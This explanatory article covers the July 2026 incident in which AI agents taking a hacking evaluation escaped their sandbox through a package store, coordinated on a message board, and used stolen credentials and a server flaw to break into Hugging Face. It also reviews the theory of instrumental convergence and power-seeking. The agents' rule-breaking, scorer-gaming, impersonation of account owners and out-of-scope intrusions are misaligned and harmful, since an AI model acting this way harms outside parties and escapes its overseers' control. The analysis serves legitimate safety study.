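# How a narrow goal can lead AI agents to attack outside systems: instrumental reasoning, compute and communication

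## What happened in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, and had given each one a single piece of software to attack, inside an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Several hundred agents worked together over about five days to attack Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

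AI safety theorists have long argued that systems with very different goals will tend to find the same things useful, such as access and resources, so a system could do a great deal of harm without having a harmful aim. This idea is called instrumental convergence. For years the argument rested largely on thought experiments. The Hugging Face incident is a large real case, with records of what the agents did and of much of the reasoning they wrote down as they did it.

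### The test

In this field, an agent is a language model that chooses actions, carries them out with tools such as a command line, and acts on the results over many steps. It usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do.

The evaluation in this case was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, the agent is given one flaw in one program and must produce a working exploit, an attack that uses the flaw to gain some control over the program. OpenAI's version had 898 tasks. To prove success, the agent submits a flag, a secret string that it should be able to read only by breaking in. An automatic scorer then determines whether the submission passes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the instructions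 told the agents to use the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

The warning was there because a flag is meant to show skill, and an agent that copies the string from somebody else's solution hasn't shown any. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the score's designers did not intend.

Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computing environment with no intended connection to other systems, with one exception. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch packages from an internal store, which ran on Artifactory, a product from the firm JFrog. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, this exception mattered because the store could reach the internet, while the sandboxes could not. All the sandboxes also used the same store, so anything that one agent managed to leave there,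 another could find.

### From stray notes to an attack

The trouble began in training rather than in ExploitGym. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and started writing their own. This required no hacking, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the store. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet, helped partly by what others had posted. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this around the time it happened.

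On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym turned their ordinary access to the store into administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. So it continued for another week, until the volume of agent traffic knocked out the store late on 4 July.

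Over the two days after that outage, OpenAI's responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the store offline, replaced it with a clean one, fixed the vulnerability and reported it to JFrog. The old messages disappeared with the old store. By OpenAI's own account, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

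This time OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several large ExploitGym experiments. A few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, some of them reached the internet through the rebuilt store. They then exploited a second flaw in the store, which nobody had known about. By the afternoon, agents were swapping messages again. At about 23:00, an agent that had concluded its task was unsolvable posted a request for help in a place that became the incident's main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages there.

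On 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for reaching other sites. They did not breach Modal's own platform. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had left public, and shared them on the board. Before dawn on 11 July, agents discovered that uploading a specially built dataset caused a Hugging Face server to expose internal data, including production credentials. At 16:07 that afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine for the first time.

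Less than 13 hours after that, the agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters. By the end, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. They also changed a private source repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, but it was never merged.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board ended their runs at the same moment, including all eleven that the outside investigators had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Nobody has explained why, though Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process killed them. The remaining agents carried on until 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out.

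### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident, on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know whose it was. It considered whether the model was a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or an open one with no such rules. It was actually an AI company's unreleased model in the middle of a test.

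OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. Agents in a later run, some of them using another unreleased model, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access to it. Agents also took control of machines in the company's research infrastructure and read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a central store. This activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which was over by then. At 12:03 on 19 July it set off the alert that led responders to start shutting down ExploitGym about five and a half hours later.

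While they were cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because its intruder had used them. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was the attacker, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, singles out as the best detail in the whole story. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. On 21 July, a week after the intrusion ended and more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

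### Scale

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, though Wijk and colleagues note that some may have taken part only briefly.

The view from the other end is similar in magnitude. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, contains 17,613 logged actions from 9 to 13 July. (The replay starts two days before OpenAI's date for the compromise because it includes the preparations on the machine at Modal.)

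OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running, so the 1,200 on the board were well under a tenth of the total. Most agents in these experiments seem never to have found the board.

### The models, and the safeguards that were off

Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI used for internal research. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI says that the unreleased model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. Only a few OpenAI employees ever used the model, and the company has since cut off access to it.

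As Wijk and colleagues understood it, the internal research model was neither built to display dangerous tendencies so that researchers could study them, nor a "helpful-only" model, a version developers keep that has had no training to refuse harmful requests. They were relying on OpenAI for this information, however, and OpenAI removed some of what they had written about how it trained and used the model.

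Several protections in OpenAI's commercial products were missing or weaker in the test. The most important were the classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous hacking, which were missing. The models were also less likely to refuse cyberattack requests than the versions customers get. The agents lacked the standing instructions that encourage OpenAI's commercial coding agents to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed risky actions before they went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these differences as "reduced safeguards".

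The company did this on purpose, for a sensible reason. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, so that it could decide what protections they would need before release. It couldn't measure that with a model that refused to attack anything. ExploitGym also consists entirely of hacking tasks, so classifiers that block hacking would block the test.

This partly explains why nothing stopped the agents, and Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would likely have blocked many of their actions. It explains much less about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Removing a general barrier to hacking does not give agents a reason to target a particular company, and their instructions still confined them to one flaw in one program.

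### Who investigated, and how far to trust them

Hugging Face worked from its own logs. It followed its first disclosure with a fuller technical account on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which shows representative commands with the live secrets removed. The logs are about as good as evidence gets for what happened on Hugging Face's own machines, but the commands in them give little indication of what the agent was trying to achieve. Hugging Face also relied on AI for the analysis. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the attack data, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run itself.

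OpenAI had the most complete access and the most to lose. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, in a role assisting its lawyers. OpenAI's account has changed over time. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement left out an earlier alert that staff had set aside on 27 June. The August technical report includes the earlier alert, a table of events timed to the minute, and an admission that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) still found things that the company had not disclosed.

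It is reasonable to trust OpenAI's reassuring judgements less than the embarrassing facts it reports. For example, OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events, but its own report describes agents leaving each other notes and getting onto the internet without permission two months earlier.

The only outsiders to read the agents' reasoning were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, and a copy of the message board. Their report is the main source on why the agents acted as they did.

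OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or anything after 13 July, including the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim quotations from the chain of thought. The investigators write that, apart from removals they flag in the text, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also openly acknowledge that, when negotiating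 over the text, they considered the risk of deterring other companies from inviting investigators in.

The bigger problem was the amount of material. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), and three people could not read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One agent missed a large part of the data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also found that the model's summaries tended to favor whichever agent it was reading about, so a plainly deceptive act could sound innocent. They saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had been.

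The transcripts also have weaknesses. At least 96 of them contain entries that the agents faked, all of them small-scale tests as far as anyone can tell. Nearly all of the sampled agents had used the board, so the transcripts document those agents well but offer little evidence about why most agents never used it.

The sequence of events is well established, because two companies with opposed interests kept separate logs that fit together, down to the stolen credentials. Small differences remain, such as whether the agent on 10 July found two working credentials (Wijk and colleagues) or fourteen (OpenAI), but they don't change the overall account. The size of the collaboration is almost as well established. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they estimate that their transcripts cover the agents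 that wrote well over 95% of the traffic.

The evidence about the agents' motive is weaker because it depends on chains of thought that AI readers selected and summarised. OpenAI has maintained since July that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mostly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. In both main accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face for the sake of ExploitGym, and no one has found evidence of a grudge against the company or a larger plan.

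### A small goal and a large attack

In its first statement, OpenAI described the models as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Each agent stood to gain only a pass on one exercise, yet hundreds of them broke into a company's production servers and went through its credentials and private code.

Three features of the test may help explain the attack. The first is the narrow goal, which rewarded a single result and gave no weight to anything else, including Hugging Face's security. The second is compute. OpenAI let some agents work for days, and it says they used a "substantial amount" of inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works, to find a way onto the internet. The third is the channel between agents. One agent found a credential on a Friday morning, and the channel let hundreds of others use it by Saturday. Compute and a channel clearly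 make an attack easier to carry out, but it is less clear why a goal as small as a passing score would lead to one.

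## Why can a narrow goal call for far-reaching means?

Someone who wants a cup of coffee uses small means, such as walking to the kitchen, because they also want to have money, get enough sleep and stay out of prison. These other wants, rather than the wish for coffee itself, rule out most of the possible ways of getting it. Without them, it is much less obvious what would keep the means in proportion to the goal.

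### Three senses of "narrow"

A goal can be narrow because it rewards only one result, which in ExploitGym is a submission that passes the scorer. Such a goal leaves an agent freer than a richer goal would. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system whose objective depends on only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective holds them in place. The result can be bad for anyone who cares about one of those other things.

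A goal can also be narrow because it concerns a small domain, such as chess or a single flaw in one program. In a 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines and copy itself, unless its designers were very careful. An ordinary chess program has the same goal but does none of this, because it can only choose among legal moves. An agent with a command line and a network connection has far more options, and giving it a task that concerns a single program doesn't remove any of them. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to remove them, but the agent could still reach the package store.

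Finally, a goal can come with a limit on effort, such as "spend an hour on this" or "stop when it's good enough". This limits the means, since most far-reaching plans take a lot of work, but it restricts how much an agent does more than what kinds of action it takes. An agent with only five minutes can still use a stranger's leaked password if it finds one in that time.

ExploitGym's goal was narrow in its result and its domain, but much less so in effort, since some agents had days to work.

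### A rule for choosing

A simple decision rule makes the argument more exact. For each action a that an agent could take, let p(a) be the chance that the agent will pass if it takes a, and let h(a) be the harm that a does outside the task. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

p(a) − λh(a)

where λ (lambda) is the weight that the agent gives to outside harm, measured in chances of passing. A goal that rewards one result and nothing else sets λ to zero. The agent then ranks its actions purely by how likely they are to lead to a pass.

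Suppose an agent is given a task that, by mistake, has no solution of the intended kind. A pass scores 1, and reporting that the task is impossible scores 0. The agent thinks that probing a system outside its scope has a 1% chance of leading to a pass. If λ is zero, leaving the scope carries no penalty, so the probe is worth 0.01 and the agent chooses it over the report. If the penalty is 0.05, the probe is worth −0.04 and the agent reports that the task is impossible.

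| Action | Chance of passing | Value if λ = 0 | Value with a charge of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report "impossible" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-shot probe outside the scope | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Promising break-in outside the scope | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The 1% isn't doing much work in this example. With λ at zero, and if trying costs nothing, a chance of one in a million would also beat the report. The last row shows a limit of the charge, which is a price and not a ban. An agent that sees a 30% chance will pay 0.05 and go ahead. (Researchers call charges of this kind impact penalties.)

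*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot with a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, that rewards winning games against good players. The function gives no negative weight to theft or murder, which is the λ = 0 case. The robot could use more processing power, so it has a reason to break into computers, and it could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks. Omohundro proposed adding "prosocial terms" to the utility function, which amounts to raising λ above zero.

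Arguments of this type need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The rule here assumes that an action promotes the goal if it raises the chance of passing.

An agent that maximises expected utility is also an idealisation. *AI prediction case study 5*, an essay on Omohundro's argument, notes that working out the expected utility of every possible action takes too much computation, so real agents can be only approximately rational. A language model presumably falls further short of the ideal, since it weighs up only the few ideas that occur to it. But the example needs only an agent that thinks of the probe, sees that it might help, and has no reason against it.

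### Why a bounded goal need not bound effort

An agent can pass a given task only once, so one might expect it to do what is needed and stop, unlike an agent told to make as much money as possible.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on long-term risks from AI, explained why an AI may keep working on a limited task after it seems complete. His example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flood. Soares imagines the broom as a program that looks for actions with a high expected score. The broom gets no extra points for adding water once the cauldron is full, but it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Even if it puts the probability at 99.9%, it can raise that slightly by fetching more water, in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the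 brim. So it carries on while it has time and water, even though Mickey wanted it, in Soares's phrase, to "not try too hard".

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the same point about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can recount them, check each one against the specification, and fix any that fall short. It can then test them again in case the first tests contained a mistake, and could even seek more resources to run more tests. Each round of tests is worth less than the one before, but its value never reaches zero.

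Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the agent starts with a 0.1% doubt about its paperclips, and each round of checking removes half of the remaining doubt. The first round adds 0.0005 to its chance of success, the second adds 0.00025, and the third adds 0.000125. If checking has no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop. If each round has a downside equivalent to lowering its chance of success by 0.0001, the agent stops after three, because a fourth would add only 0.0000625. Even a tiny downside is enough to end the checking, as long as the agent takes it into account. Bostrom includes this condition, since his agent keeps testing only while no other action has a higher expected utility, and it pursues unlimited resources only if doing so has no relevant downside.

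An agent in an evaluation has only one task, so it may gain nothing by leaving computation unused.

An agent can also stop by satisficing, which means accepting any plan whose chance of success clears a set bar instead of looking for the best one. A broom with its bar at 99% would put down the bucket once its chance of success reached 99%. This works well for an agent that has nearly succeeded, but if the task is impossible, no permitted plan clears the bar, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't settle what the agent should do then. If it keeps looking, the first plan to clear the bar may be far outside the scope. A scorer that gave credit for correctly reporting "impossible" would help more in this case, because the agent could lose that credit by carrying on.

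Remaining doubt therefore matters both before and after an agent finds a solution. An agent that has found none may doubt that it has tried everything, and an agent that holds a flag may doubt that the scorer will accept it. If Wijk and colleagues are right, doubt about the scorer motivated the July attack, and having a correct answer doesn't remove that doubt.

Russell's coffee-fetching robot shows, as the broom does not, that even a modest task with a clear end can give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. The robot can't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has this reason even without a fear of death or a wish to live. In Soares's version of the story, a robot going to the supermarket for milk takes the safer of two routes because that makes it more likely to come back with the milk. Staying intact is a harmless and even welcome subgoal here, but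 it becomes a problem when the main threat to the errand is a person who might switch the robot off.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

A robot fetching milk, a robot fetching coffee and a robot playing chess all have a reason to stay switched on. The instrumental convergence thesis generalises from cases like these.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, published at a conference early the next year, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Systems would try to understand and improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and their utility functions from change, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He thought barriers wouldn't help much, predicting in the conference talk that a system with a reason to modify itself would treat any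 barrier as another problem to solve.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard form. Some things, he wrote, would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists tomorrow can still work on its goal tomorrow.
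- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent that keeps its present goal will go on serving it. Bostrom considers this in a sense more basic than survival, especially for software that can easily copy itself.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better tools get more of what the agent wants out of the same materials.
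- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that most people file a tax return every year, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

He also attached conditions that popular versions of the thesis tend to leave out. An agent with access to good advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. An agent may do better to leave resources alone if it can't acquire them easily or if it has rivals of similar strength. The thesis predicts only that agents will pursue these things, not how they will do it.

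The thesis depends on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If intelligence brought good values with it, an intelligent agent would have its own reasons not to rob the bank.

### What the theorems prove

For several years these arguments rested on examples. Two groups then tried to prove something.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares published the first of the formal results in 2016. They modelled an agent in an environment made up of separate regions, with fixed rules for how each region changes and how resources spent in one period produce resources in the next. They showed that an agent can be completely indifferent to what happens in a region and still take its resources, as long as it gains more resources than it uses to extract them. This is the formal result closest to the λ = 0 case, because the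 agent does damage in a region its goal doesn't cover. But Tarsney (2025) objects in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the model assumes too much detail about the world to be enough support for a thesis about a wide range of situations.

Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems in 2021, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) explains them carefully. The theorems use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to another. The agent collects a reward that depends on its state, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. An agent behaves optimally if it maximizes its total discounted reward.

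Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state gives an agent a lot of power if the agent could do well from there whatever its goal.

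They then prove that states with more options have at least as much power for most reward functions. They also prove that when two actions lead into separate parts of the world, and one part offers everything the other does and more, choosing the larger part is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions. They define "most" by taking any reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice.

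In a small decision tree, an agent can either shut down, which leads to outcome A, or go through a door and then choose between outcomes B and C. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. If delay doesn't matter, the agent shuts down only in the two assignments where A gets the 3, and goes through the door in the other four. With nine outcomes behind the door and a different reward for each outcome, it would shut down in only one assignment in ten. None of these assignments rewards survival itself. The agent usually avoids shutdown because the highest reward is more likely to be among the several outcomes behind the door than at A.

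Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### The philosophers' objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from the claim that certain things would be useful to have to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get. Whether a pursuit is rational depends on its drawbacks, the chance of failure, and what else the agent could be doing. Gallow also uses an example of a robot and milk, but draws the opposite conclusion from Soares. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to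 upgrade its mind or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

Gallow then tests the thesis directly by asking what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, however the choice is set up. With more actions or more stages, he finds some biases. The agent favours actions with predictable results, because such an action is more often the best option (and also more often the worst). It favours keeping its desires as they are, at least in many simple cases. It also favours choices that allow more choices later, for the same reason that the door is the more likely choice in the decision tree.

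He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or intelligence. Favouring options that leave more choices for later can even lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Roulette leaves more later choices open, so an agent with random desires will tend to play.

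Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad argues that showing power would be useful to AI agents falls well short of showing that they would cause a catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would want power so much, and care so little about everything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

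He also objects to counting shuffled rewards. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. If real agents would go in too, designers could easily disable dangerous ones. It seems much more plausible that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In that case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which seriously weakens the step from the mathematics to a forecast about real agents.

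Tarsney replied to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He thinks they found gaps in the arguments for convergence but didn't refute it, and he tries to fill some of those gaps. He replaces the reinforcement learning setting with ordinary decision trees, in which an agent with a randomly generated utility function maximises expected utility. His simplest definition of an agent's power is the range of results it can bring about, where a "result" may be a set of odds over several outcomes.

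He proves that if one branch of a tree offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to take the larger branch. If the larger branch extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it, and would even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to do so. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could always do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Free information fits too, since an agent can ignore what it learns.

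This is consistent with the Russian roulette example. Tarsney's results don't apply there because neither option offers everything the other does. The safe option guarantees survival, while roulette offers things that the safe option doesn't. He accepts that real choices usually involve losing something either way, and he proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options. He expects convergence to be a better guide to agents that have a real chance of gaining near-total power. For other agents, his defence preserves the thesis as a tendency but leaves it much less useful for predicting what they will do.

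### One known goal

Gallow, Tarsney and Turner all ask what to expect from an agent when nobody knows what it wants. The argument about ExploitGym starts with a known goal, a passing score, so most of the dispute about random goals is irrelevant to it. We can ask directly whether breaking into a server would help achieve that goal, without counting how many shuffled reward functions would favour doing so. For the same reason, the theorems can't support the argument. Thorstad makes this point with an agent that values being shut down at 3 and nothing else at more than 2. Most ways of shuffling its values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent will shut down because it acts on the values it has.

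An agent whose goal has λ at zero cares, by definition, only about where it ends up and not about what it does along the way. Gallow criticises earlier formal work for assuming that agents in general are like this. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi, he says, might not want to take time off to disempower humanity. His criticism is fair when applied to a claim about all possible desires, but the assumption is correct for an agent that really has a goal with λ at zero.

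The argument therefore depends on two assumptions that no theorem can establish. First, the agent must expect that going outside the scope is a better way to pass than any alternative, even with the drawbacks counted. Gallow's milk case fails this condition because the detour delays the milk. Second, λ must be close to zero in the agent, which is a much stronger claim than that it is zero in the scorer. An agent may still take Hugging Face's security into account when the scorer doesn't.

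Thorstad doubts that language models pursue a stated goal by any means necessary. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds, which he takes as a sign that language models limit what they will do for a goal, even when the goal leaves out everything else that matters.

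The answer suggests that the model can recognise a monstrous plan. It is weaker evidence about what an agent will do, because Thorstad described the harm in the question and asked the model to judge it. An agent in the middle of a long task has to notice the harm itself, and its next step may only be to test whether a password works.

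## How did steps that each served the task add up to an attack?

An agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine about 65 hours after the first message on the main board. The attack grew out of a series of smaller decisions in between. The agents' written reasoning shows fairly well what they wanted and believed at each point.

### From an impossible task to an answer they didn't trust

Each agent was supposed to exploit one specified flaw in one target program, which ran on a separate machine. Agents usually failed. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best model tested solved 157 of the 898 tasks within two hours. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw at all. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22%, for which none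 of its models had ever produced a correct answer. This figure may be lower than the estimate because OpenAI's scorer accepts a correct flag however the agent got it. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agent that started the main board, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had one of the impossible tasks. It was looking for a way around the task before it realized the task was impossible. ExploitGym's targets are published software, so a stuck agent often thinks of downloading a different version or finding instructions online, and the package store was the obvious place to try. The rules allowed agents to fetch packages, but PHASEONE10841 went further. It hoped the store would leak code or other information, found that it could create folders there, and tested whether doing so could help it cheat.

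About seven hours after that discovery, the agent had concluded that the flaw it was working on affected only data that the program threw away, so exploiting it could never lead to the flag. It could have stopped and reported that the task was broken. Instead it used the store to ask other agents for help. This broke the rules too, because OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the violation was minor and did no damage.

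Within an hour of that first request, another agent suggested that the flags could be computed from public information about the benchmark. A third agent had extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that the computed one matched. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had a cheat that worked for every task about four hours after the board began.

This was well outside the scope, since an agent could now produce its flag without touching the target program. It would have ruined OpenAI's measurement but harmed no one outside the company. If the agents had simply submitted their computed flags, they would have passed.

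### The scorer that wasn't there

The agents held back because of what they had learned about the scorer. Once online, some of them had read the benchmark's paper and public code, and they told the others. In the paper, Wang and colleagues describe capturing the flag as "necessary but not sufficient". A second AI agent reads the full record of the first agent's work and decides whether that agent used the specified flaw. Using an easier flaw or copying a known public exploit counts as a failure.

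The agents called this kind of scorer "causal" because it would check how an agent had obtained its flag. They also worried that the judge would search the record for the flag's first appearance. If so, an agent that had seen its computed flag might fail even if it later built a convincing exploit. The agents called such an agent "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

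OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge and checked only the flag. OpenAI calls the agents' efforts a "failed metagame". Metagaming is its term for reasoning about how a test is scored in order to score higher. OpenAI says that in many cases agents were still working to exploit Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, for no gain in score.

The agents' belief was wrong but reasonable. OpenAI had warned in its instructions that other approaches would fail, and two OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper. Other benchmarks use similar checks. *CyberBinGym* (2026), which came out after the incident, also requires more than a matching flag and examines how the agent obtained it. On a test that did have a judge, the agents would have had the same reasons, and better ones, to look for a way around it, so the attack shouldn't be dismissed as a freak misunderstanding.

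The agents also had no easy way to find out they were wrong. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent that passed couldn't tell the others. An agent with plenty of time left could hold off on submitting its flag and look for something safer.

Their theory had a flaw. A judge that read the full record would presumably also see the chain of thought, where the agents discussed cheating quite openly. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why this didn't seem to concern the agents, but suggest that the models may have learned in training that scorers ignore their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

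The agents took the warning in the instructions as information about the scorer, whereas an agent that cared about the rule for its own sake would have taken it as a reason to stop. In the earlier decision rule, the warning lowered p(a), the chance of passing, for the cheat that would have hurt nobody else, but it did not change λ, the weight on outside harm. So the agents gave up on that cheat and looked for one that could get past a judge.

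### Why Hugging Face?

To get past the judge, the agents needed information about how it worked. Some aimed to swap their target for an easier one, and others aimed to alter the record of their work or interfere with the scoring. They were now targeting OpenAI's testing equipment rather than the one program they had permission to attack, but that equipment was still inside the company running the test.

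At about 08:00 on 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a dataset on Hugging Face. It held records of GLM-5, an open model, attempting a related benchmark called CyberGym. This was a good lead because Wang and colleagues took many of their tasks from CyberGym, so the records might include work on the same programs, or some sign of how a scorer had treated that work. But the dataset's owner had to approve each request for access. The agent asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

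An agent called 38148c took up the search and found other people's credentials the next morning. Agents began using them to request access to private datasets, and a few requests succeeded. One agent chose a stolen account because it looked well established and so seemed more likely to win approval. The agents were still asking for information, but they were now impersonating strangers to get it.

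Other requests went unanswered, some datasets didn't accept requests, and Hugging Face blocked some of the agents as bots. The agents started looking for ways around these obstacles. Early on 11 July, 38148c found the flaw that made a Hugging Face server reveal its files. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to use it, and an attempt to read one restricted dataset became an attack on the servers that held everyone's datasets.

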